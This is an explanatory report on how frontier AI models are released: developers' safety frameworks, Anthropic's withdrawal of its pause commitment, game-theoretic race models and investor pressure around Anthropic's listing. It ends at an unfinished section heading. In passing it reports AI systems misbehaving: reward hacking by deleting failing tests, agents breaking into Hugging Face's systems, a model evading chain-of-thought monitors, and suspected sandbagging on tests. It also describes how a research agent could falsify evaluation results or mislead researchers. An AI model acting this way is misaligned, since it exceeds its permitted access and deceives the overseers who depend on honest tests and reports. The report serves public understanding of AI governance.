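# Release decisions for frontier AI under commercial and military pressure, and the release of autonomous research agents

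## How a frontier model is released, and who decides

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model that is among the most capable at a given time. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write software, operate computers and, increasingly, do research. Releasing a model means making it available outside the company that built it, either to everyone or to selected customers. Most frontier models are American, and under American law releasing one, unlike releasing a new drug, does not require a licence. The decision therefore falls mainly to the developer, which follows rules it has largely written itself and faces pressure from investors, customers and defence ministries that want the product and from competitors that are about to release their own.

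Seven developers build most of the models in question:

- OpenAI (United States) makes ChatGPT. It is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, and a non-profit foundation controls it.
- Anthropic (United States) makes Claude. It too is a public benefit corporation, with Amazon and Google among its investors.
- Google (United States) makes Gemini and belongs to the listed company Alphabet.
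- Meta (United States) makes the Muse models. It is a listed company under the control of its founder, Mark Zuckerberg.
- xAI (United States) makes Grok and is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX.
- Mistral (France) is a private company, with the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML among its shareholders.
- DeepSeek (China) is a private company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer.

### From pretraining to general release

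Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model processes a vast body of text, code and images, and software adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it is good at predicting what comes next. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Much of a model's skill at long tasks with tools, such as repairing a large program, comes from this second stage, as do some of its faults, including reward hacking. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes reward hacking as completing a task by unintended and often risky means because they yield a higher reward. For example, a model might delete the tests that a program keeps failing so that the program appears to pass.

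A chief executive can stop a model at the outset by refusing it computing power, or halt its training later. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold after that, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its next model, Astra, looked like an unusually serious cybersecurity risk.

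Astra's release shows the later stages of the process. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the highest danger level in its own rules. It then paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, and promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level. Two days later, 27 days after the first warning, the company published OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and began the release. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. This one runs to more than seventy pages and includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security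 Institute and by Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation.

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). During research the model works in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. Since the Hugging Face incident, the sandboxes used in frontier training have had no live internet connection. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model, before or without release. Employees can then let the model reach the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, as the Chinese technology site ITHome reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A model that no customer has seen may therefore already be working on the developer's most sensitive systems, which a veto on release does not prevent.

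External deployment often begins with a limited release, either to chosen customers or with some capabilities blocked. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. It planned to expand access within weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Twelve days later, OpenAI made two other models generally available, which its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as tools for everyday and demanding professional work. A developer can still withdraw a model after general release if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does.

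### Research agents

An autonomous research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research tasks, including AI research, over hours or days with little human help. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes several tests of this ability, and the newsletter writer thezvi quotes the descriptions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In one test, the model has to reduce the time it takes to train a small language model from scratch to a specified accuracy. An agent might read the training code, change part of it, time a training run and try again.

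A good research agent is valuable to its developer before any customer pays for it, because it speeds up work on the next model. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, and it is called "full" when no human takes part. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI says full recursive self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. This is a developer's claim about its own field, and it leaves open how much of the work agents already do with people still involved.

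### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which it requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a simple example, with only two levels, High and Critical, in three areas. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

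| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | It automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | It finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
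| AI self-improvement | It is worth as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline | It fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by generational progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

At High, OpenAI must have security controls while it develops a model and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The requirements differ by area, which is important for research agents. Before large-scale internal deployment, a model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment, meaning a failure to pursue what its developers and users intend or to stay within what they authorise. For High in self-improvement, the table of thresholds specifies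 only security controls. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released at that level. The company also added monitoring and alignment checks, which thezvi considers real but probably insufficient "if it mattered most".

The procedure starts with automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. Staff collect the results in a Capabilities Report. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders, then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, and may first order a "deep dive" with human experts or outside testers. If the model has crossed it, a Safeguards Report must list the ways the harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the remaining risk. OpenAI now also asks for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system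 is acceptably safe in a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", as quoted in The Indian Express, so it does not yet claim to meet that standard.

Under the strictest rule in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Because OpenAI specifies the safeguards itself, it also determines how long the halt lasts. In April 2025 the company expected to revise the framework again before any model reached Critical. A rewrite was in progress in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But when Astra reached Critical on 1 September, the announcement still linked to the April 2025 version.

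OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that real-world risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, find that it adds no meaningful overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

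### Who can say no

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group. The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. All of them depend on the staff who run the tests, whose status is disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

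Outside assessors provide a second view, and some work as embedded evaluators, with access inside a developer close to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for this role in November 2026.

Investors can influence a release by providing or withholding money and, where their shares carry the right, by choosing directors, but they do not ordinarily vote on it. Government customers can refuse a contract or set its terms. The US government can go further by designating a supplier a supply-chain risk, which bars its products from certain government contracts. Both groups can push a developer towards release as easily as away from it.

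Regulators have stronger powers in some places than in others. China requires a security assessment before a chatbot service opens to the public, and the European Commission can call on a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. To satisfy that law and the European code of practice, OpenAI publishes a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside the first. The two may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the second depends on legal thresholds for computing power. Courts can block a company or a government agency, but only after someone sues.

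### What the deciders can know about a model

Interpretability methods read a model's internal computation to find out what it represents and why the model acts as it does. As a model produces each token, a word or piece of a word, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that researchers train to recognise a pattern in those numbers, such as one that tends to accompany deception. OpenAI uses probes as the first layer of its monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The probes check every token and pass suspicious cases to other AI systems for investigation, but detecting a known pattern still falls far short of explaining why the model acts as it does.

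In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model or a person checks the reasoning text that many models write before they answer or act. The method works only as long as the text reveals what matters, such as a plan to cheat. If a grader penalises incriminating sentences during training, the model may stop writing them but continue the behaviour, which is why OpenAI recommends that automated graders never see the reasoning. Even so, the GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evades this monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

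Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it can make the model's behaviour in tests unrepresentative. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than its predecessor. The model's biology results were uneven, and thezvi suspects that it noticed the tests and deliberately underperformed, which is known as sandbagging, but the scores alone cannot settle whether he is right. The Preparedness Framework proposes that testers facing sandbagging should work around it or assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. OpenAI has also recommended that developers track evaluation awareness during training and set levels at which it blocks further progress.

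Such evidence accumulates slowly, but staff can use a stronger model from the day internal deployment begins, and customers pay for it from the day of release. This is the central difficulty in every release decision. Developers learn how the model behaves in unusual conditions through months of testing and monitoring, and sometimes from an accident. In OpenAI's view, even a careful capability test gives only a minimum, because better tools and techniques keep drawing more out of the same model afterwards. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its ability to understand, align and secure its models "must stay ahead" of their capabilities, and conceded that its stricter requirements slow releases. The precautions also cost money. Help Net Security reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed for the model activity it covers. A developer that waits accepts the delay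 and expense now for knowledge it will have later, and a competitor that does not wait can take its customers in the meantime.

One argument against a long delay is that stronger models will also speed up the work of understanding them. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. If so, a long delay would slow the checking of models as well as their release. The argument has some merit, but it requires relying on the systems whose reliability is in question. The GPT-6.2 system card, in a passage thezvi quotes, describes how a research agent could alter evaluation results or mislead researchers about an experiment, in work that looks ordinary and does no immediate harm.

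## Promises to pause, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its own in February 2026

A developer that expects pressure later can bind itself in advance. Anthropic tried this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework published by a frontier developer. In it, Anthropic promised to stop if safety work fell behind, but it withdrew that promise before it was seriously tested.

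### What Anthropic promised

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous capability, including the models of 2023. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed a low level of autonomy. Each level required its own measures against misuse and theft of the model weights. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could comply with the measures for their level.

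The promise left Anthropic almost no room to cite rivals as a reason not to pause. Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". Williams and Freund recall in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the one exception was an "extreme emergency", for example a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". It also argued at the launch that the threat of a pause would speed up safety work, since solving the safety problem would allow further training.

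The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception considerably. Under the clause as it appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. In that case, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The other duties remained strict on paper. If Anthropic could not protect a model adequately even with interim measures, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights, and it would pause the pretraining of any equally capable successor until its security was good enough.

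The competitor clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is narrower than Anthropic's was. It applies only after a rival's release, while Anthropic's also covered a rival that was only on track to build a dangerous model. OpenAI also committed to staying more protective than the rival. Anthropic made no such commitment, though it did promise to lobby for regulation. Both companies left it to themselves to decide whether the conditions were met.

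A developer can fall short of a commitment without invoking a clause that allows it. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in its consumer app without a model card (which other developers call a system card). Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models. It described the release as experimental and published a short card about three weeks later. The public was using the model throughout, so the experimental label changed Google's obligation to publish but not the public's exposure to the model.

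### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The existing ASL-3 protections remain company commitments. Security strong enough to resist theft by states, which the old policy would have required for the most capable research models, is now a recommendation to the industry.

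In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic cannot yet match them. To count as "highly capable", a model must be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

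The old promise depended on the state of Anthropic's safeguards, whereas the new one depends mostly on Anthropic's place in the race. Neither commitment to delay applies when several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is the situation people worry about most.

The change matters most for research agents. Under the old policy, once a model could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher working remotely, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but conceded that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later the company removed the threshold, leaving only the much higher one about compressing two years of AI progress into one. The timing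 looks bad, but Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had done the analysis and avoided only the obligation to conclude that the risk was acceptable before going on.

In place of its promise to pause, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals. The reports must cover unreleased models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, which is an improvement over documents that appear only at release. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that rivals already impose the risk, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy.

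Readers took the new text to mean that Anthropic would no longer pause at all, but in April the company clarified that it was still free to do so. In the July text, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic goes slightly further and says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the appendix does not cover. This is a statement of intent that does not specify what would trigger a pause, though Anthropic did delay training in November 2026.

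### The reasons, and the replies

Anthropic's central argument is about collective action. If one developer stops while others continue with weak protections, those others set the pace, and the developer that stopped loses its ability to do safety research and to influence anybody. Anthropic (2026) added three difficulties in its announcement. First, the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either, and stronger models had appeared by the time a slow laboratory trial was finished. Second, the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the security needed at higher levels, since the research institute RAND describes its top standard as "currently not possible". Firstpost's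 *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation to Business Insider.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it more candidly than the official announcement does. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that the old policy put "an enormous amount of pressure" on staff to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because finding otherwise would have forced a ruinous pause. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure. He also sees no way to secure model weights against state-backed thieves within about two years without halting development, perhaps for years, or doing something equivalent. He does not expect a halt by one company to alert others to the danger while the evidence remains inconclusive, and thinks it would look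 like a false alarm.

The point about pressure is the best argument for the change. If a company would lose its business when a model crosses a threshold, its own testers will be reluctant to find that one has, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether a negative result is honest or just convenient. But this supports having someone else do the testing as much as it supports dropping the pause.

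Karnofsky also maintains that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, and that Anthropic always had language allowing it to revise its commitments if others did not match them. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But people who formed that impression in 2023 had read the policy correctly. The exception then was for emergencies only, and Anthropic was advertising the pause to a government as the policy's main feature.

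Williams and Freund, who research AI governance at the institute GovAI, were hostile to the change at first but ended mildly in favour of it. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because a published report admitting high risk will never cause as much alarm as a halt would. They also worry that other companies may copy the retreat but not the new reports. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals or board approval above some level of capability. But they doubted that the company would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to one it would not follow. Many outsiders were harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. thezvi thought that press accounts of a retreat under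 competitive pressure left a lot out but were not wrong.

The preference for honesty is hard to fault. Still, the old promise was useful even if Anthropic would have broken it, because the breach would have been public and dated, and employees and legislators could have reacted to it. Under the new policy, the same decision would draw much less attention.

### Why careful developers race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave the race argument a mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster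 at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity and ranges from 0 (the team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's safe victory is no better than disaster).

The danger rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, particularly when skill matters little compared with the speed a team gains by cutting corners. More surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams have more information.

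If two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by a margin *d*, the follower can win only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − *d*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Winning is then worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower will hold back only if *s* is no greater than *d*/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without prompting the follower to cut. If the lead exceeds *e*, the leader can take every precaution. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

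When neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, cutting safety is less attractive because it raises a team's chance of winning only somewhat. If *e* is 0.5 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, each team settles on a safety level of 0.5. The average safety level falls to one third when both teams know both capabilities.

This result is awkward for an industry that publishes benchmark scores with every release. But it concerns only information about who is ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous a given cut in safety is. No real developer knows this, and better knowledge of the danger could well make teams slow down.

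A two-firm example shows how danger affects the decision to release. Two firms have finished similar models, and each must release or hold. If only one releases, it gets 10 and the other gets 4. If both release or both hold, each gets 7. A catastrophe takes 100 off each firm's payoff, so each percentage point of risk lowers the expected payoff by 1. Holding carries no risk.

| What the firms do | One release 5% risk, two 7% | One release 2% risk, two 3% |
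|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 7 each | 7 each |
| One releases, one holds | Releaser 10 − 5 = 5; holder 4 − 5 = −1 | Releaser 10 − 2 = 8; holder 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Both release | 7 − 7 = 0 each | 7 − 3 = 4 each |

At the higher risk, a firm that expects its rival to hold should hold too, since it gets 7 by holding and 5 by releasing. A firm that expects its rival to release should also release, since it gets 0 by releasing and −1 by holding. It is therefore stable for both to hold or for both to release. Which outcome they reach depends on trust, but little is needed, since holding is the better bet as long as a firm puts the chance that its rival will hold above one in three.

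At the lower risk, trust doesn't help, because a firm does better by releasing whether its rival holds (8 against 7) or releases (4 against 2). Both firms therefore release and end with 4 each, when they would have had 7 each if both had held. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the firms can escape it only if something changes the payoffs, such as a law or an enforceable agreement.

Restraint therefore fails when the danger is moderate, and the outcome depends on the danger the firms perceive. If the true risk is 5% and both believe it is 2%, they release. If only one believes it is 2%, that firm still releases, and the cautious firm then does better to release as well, so the more optimistic firm determines the outcome for both. The outcome also depends on how much of the loss each firm would bear. A firm that would bear only 40 of the 100 treats a 5% risk as an expected loss of 2, which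 puts it back in the dilemma.

Karnofsky denies that the present situation is a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the frontier would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity. The example can include such a company. A firm that sees no risk gets 7 whether both firms hold or both release, and 10 if it releases alone, so it has nothing to gain from an agreement. A rival's promise to hold if it does will not persuade such a firm to hold, but evidence of danger or a regulator might.

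The second firm's reasoning is the "marginal risk" argument in Anthropic's policy. The rival has already released its model, putting the risk at 5%, so a second release adds only 2 points of risk and gains 3 in market position. Each step is sensible, but the firms end up at 0.

The example leaves out a lot. Real firms make these decisions repeatedly and can punish one another or build trust. They can release to a few customers, or block the dangerous capabilities. A developer that holds a release can still use the model internally to build the next one, so it may be pulling ahead. Most importantly, the example treats the risk as fixed, but a delay is meant to reduce it through testing and repair. Delaying a month to halve the risk is very different from permanently giving up first place.

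### Would a rival release anyway?

The effect of a pause depends on its length and on which rival is considered. The gap between the leading American developers is weeks or less. In November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days apart. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Release dates are a rough measure of the gap, but a company that waits a month can expect a competing product.

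Chinese developers are further back. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that their best models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the frontier by about three months, but that estimate included American models such as Meta's Llama. Both figures are averages over past models on public benchmarks, and the gaps may differ for the capabilities that worry a safety team.

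The argument from rivals is strong for American competitors and much weaker for China, at least for short delays. The United States would not have lost its lead in the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its release, but it might well lose it during a halt of several years to secure weights against foreign intelligence services. People who invoke China seldom say which kind of pause they mean. thezvi also thinks the American lead is larger than the usual accounts suggest, especially when judged by whether Chinese developers would push the frontier themselves after catching up.

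Nobody can recall open weights, so once an open model reaches a dangerous capability, withholding a closed model of the same strength protects people much less. One company's restraint can therefore keep a capability out of circulation for, at most, roughly as long as open models lag behind closed ones. That restraint can still be useful, because a few months may be enough to repair the software that the model could attack.

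### Cooperation and the "race to the top"

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition can lead companies to underinvest in safety, but that this is not inevitable. They argued that whether a company cooperates depends on factors people can change: how much it trusts the others, how much everyone gains if all cooperate, how badly it fares if it cooperates alone, how much it could gain by defecting, and how bad things get if everyone defects.

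Each of these has a counterpart in the example. Suppose an agreement to share benefits raised the value of second place from 4 to 5. At the higher risk, a firm that held while its rival released would get 0, the same as if it had also released, so it would lose nothing by waiting. Or suppose customers penalized hasty releases, lowering the value of first place from 10 to 8. At the lower risk, releasing alone would then bring 6, and both firms holding would become stable. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield recommend joint research on safety problems, more outside oversight, rewards for good conduct, and correcting false beliefs about the race, since a company that wrongly thinks its rivals are reckless will act the same way.

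Anthropic's new policy partly offers to hold back if competitors do, by promising to match those who can show that they have contained the risk. Its weak point is that it requires "strong evidence", which competitors have had few ways to give one another. Embedded evaluators could supply some of it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on a different mechanism, a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes this as showing that responsible practices are possible and letting market forces spread them. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and he reports that those companies soon take an interest in the practice. Better evidence is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of the first one, and Williams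 and Freund count eleven companies that have followed. Several governments have since required such documents by law.

The safety measures that spread, however, were fairly cheap. Frameworks, reports and filters for questions about biological weapons cost money, but they do not threaten a company's place in the market. In version 3.0, Anthropic offers to adopt a rival's better safeguard only if it can do so at comparable or lower cost, and it does not commit to delaying anything for it. A pause can put a company's market position at risk, and there was no sign of competitors rushing to adopt one. Companies can also copy a rival that weakens its commitments, so Anthropic's decision in February to withdraw its promise to pause matters beyond Anthropic.

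Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds everyone up. For thezvi this problem is close to fatal, because Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards good practice. He considers that a poor trade if the best practice on offer is still badly inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own admission, the strategy also works from second place, though less powerfully.

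Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He does want the industry to slow down, and thezvi credits him with acknowledging that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But thezvi finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong about safety, and wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would want a pause that bound every relevant party, including China. His answer would show whether he objects only to pausing alone, which better verification could address, or has deciding reasons other than the behaviour of rivals.

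## Shareholders: OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's stock market listing

Investors, as well as rivals, put pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI to keep releasing models. Both companies need enormous sums of money, and their investors expect new models to bring in revenue. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. OpenAI had restructured a year earlier, partly to make raising money easier, but it put off its own listing and kept raising money privately.

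### How investor pressure reaches a release decision

In the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), filed publicly on 26 October 2026, Anthropic wrote that its success "depends in large part" on continuing to develop the most capable models, as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. About 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay according to use and can leave quickly, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

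Anthropic's growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, thezvi attributes the slowdown to customers disliking several Claude models and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He expected a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to restore the company's momentum.

If a new model arrived a month late, and revenue stopped growing for that month before resuming its growth of 45% a quarter, revenue on every later date would be about 12% lower than without the delay. This rough estimate probably overstates the loss, because existing models would keep attracting some new business.

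Anthropic, meanwhile, must pay its bills whether or not a model is ready. It has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, largely regardless of how much computing power it uses. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts its computing and lease obligations for the next 12 months at more than $70 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Yeni Şafak estimates the long-term total at $417 billion or more, while Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* reports a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion, which includes contracts that Anthropic can cancel, such as one with SpaceX.

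Anthropic's revenue varies with use while most of these costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash and lead it to default on its financing. The company acknowledged this risk in the filing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. But a delay of a few weeks would not leave it short of cash, since it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the listing. Pausing training does not reduce the computing bill, though the company can use the idle machines to serve customers or do safety research.

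Some of Anthropic's investors also sell it chips or cloud services, so they gain in both roles if it expands. Alongside the public offering, seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of shares, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, and AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC took the rest. Their shares generally carry no votes, but the cloud companies still have influence because Anthropic depends on them for computing capacity.

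Staff also own shares, and some could sell part of their holdings from the first day of trading, with further sales allowed around earnings announcements, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. This gives them a financial reason to prefer good news at those times. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Dario Amodei, one of the founders, so a one-dollar move in the price changes his wealth by about $245 million on paper. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens their personal financial motive, though the charities would also gain from a higher price.

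Holding equity does not stop everyone from criticizing these companies. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned and accused them of "gambling with our lives" (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*).

### Safety as a risk to investors

More than 90 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risks. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to protect model weights from theft, and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. It also said its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to rivals without similar constraints.

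Long lists of risks are common in such filings, as the IPO specialist Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They also protect the company in court, because shareholders cannot easily claim they were misled about the kind of delay it had warned about. The warnings are therefore weak evidence of how often Anthropic will put safety first, but they make it legally easier for the company to do so.

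In the filing, Anthropic also warned that when models are used to build their successors, a flaw could pass from one model to the next and be hard to detect, and new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. Yet thezvi considers this automation of research the core of Anthropic's business plan, since the company also claims that it will lose to rivals without it. If he is right, investors are paying for the internal use of research agents as well as for products, and a rule that delayed only releases would leave much of the commercial pressure in place.

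Safety work also competes for money. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic called this work "resource-intensive" with unclear returns but did not say how much it spends on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The company had separately reported that safety used about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July.

Enforcing its rules costs Anthropic revenue. The company estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. It keeps earning revenue from such customers while it investigates them.

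thezvi thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. He also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

### OpenAI's foundation and its terms with two states

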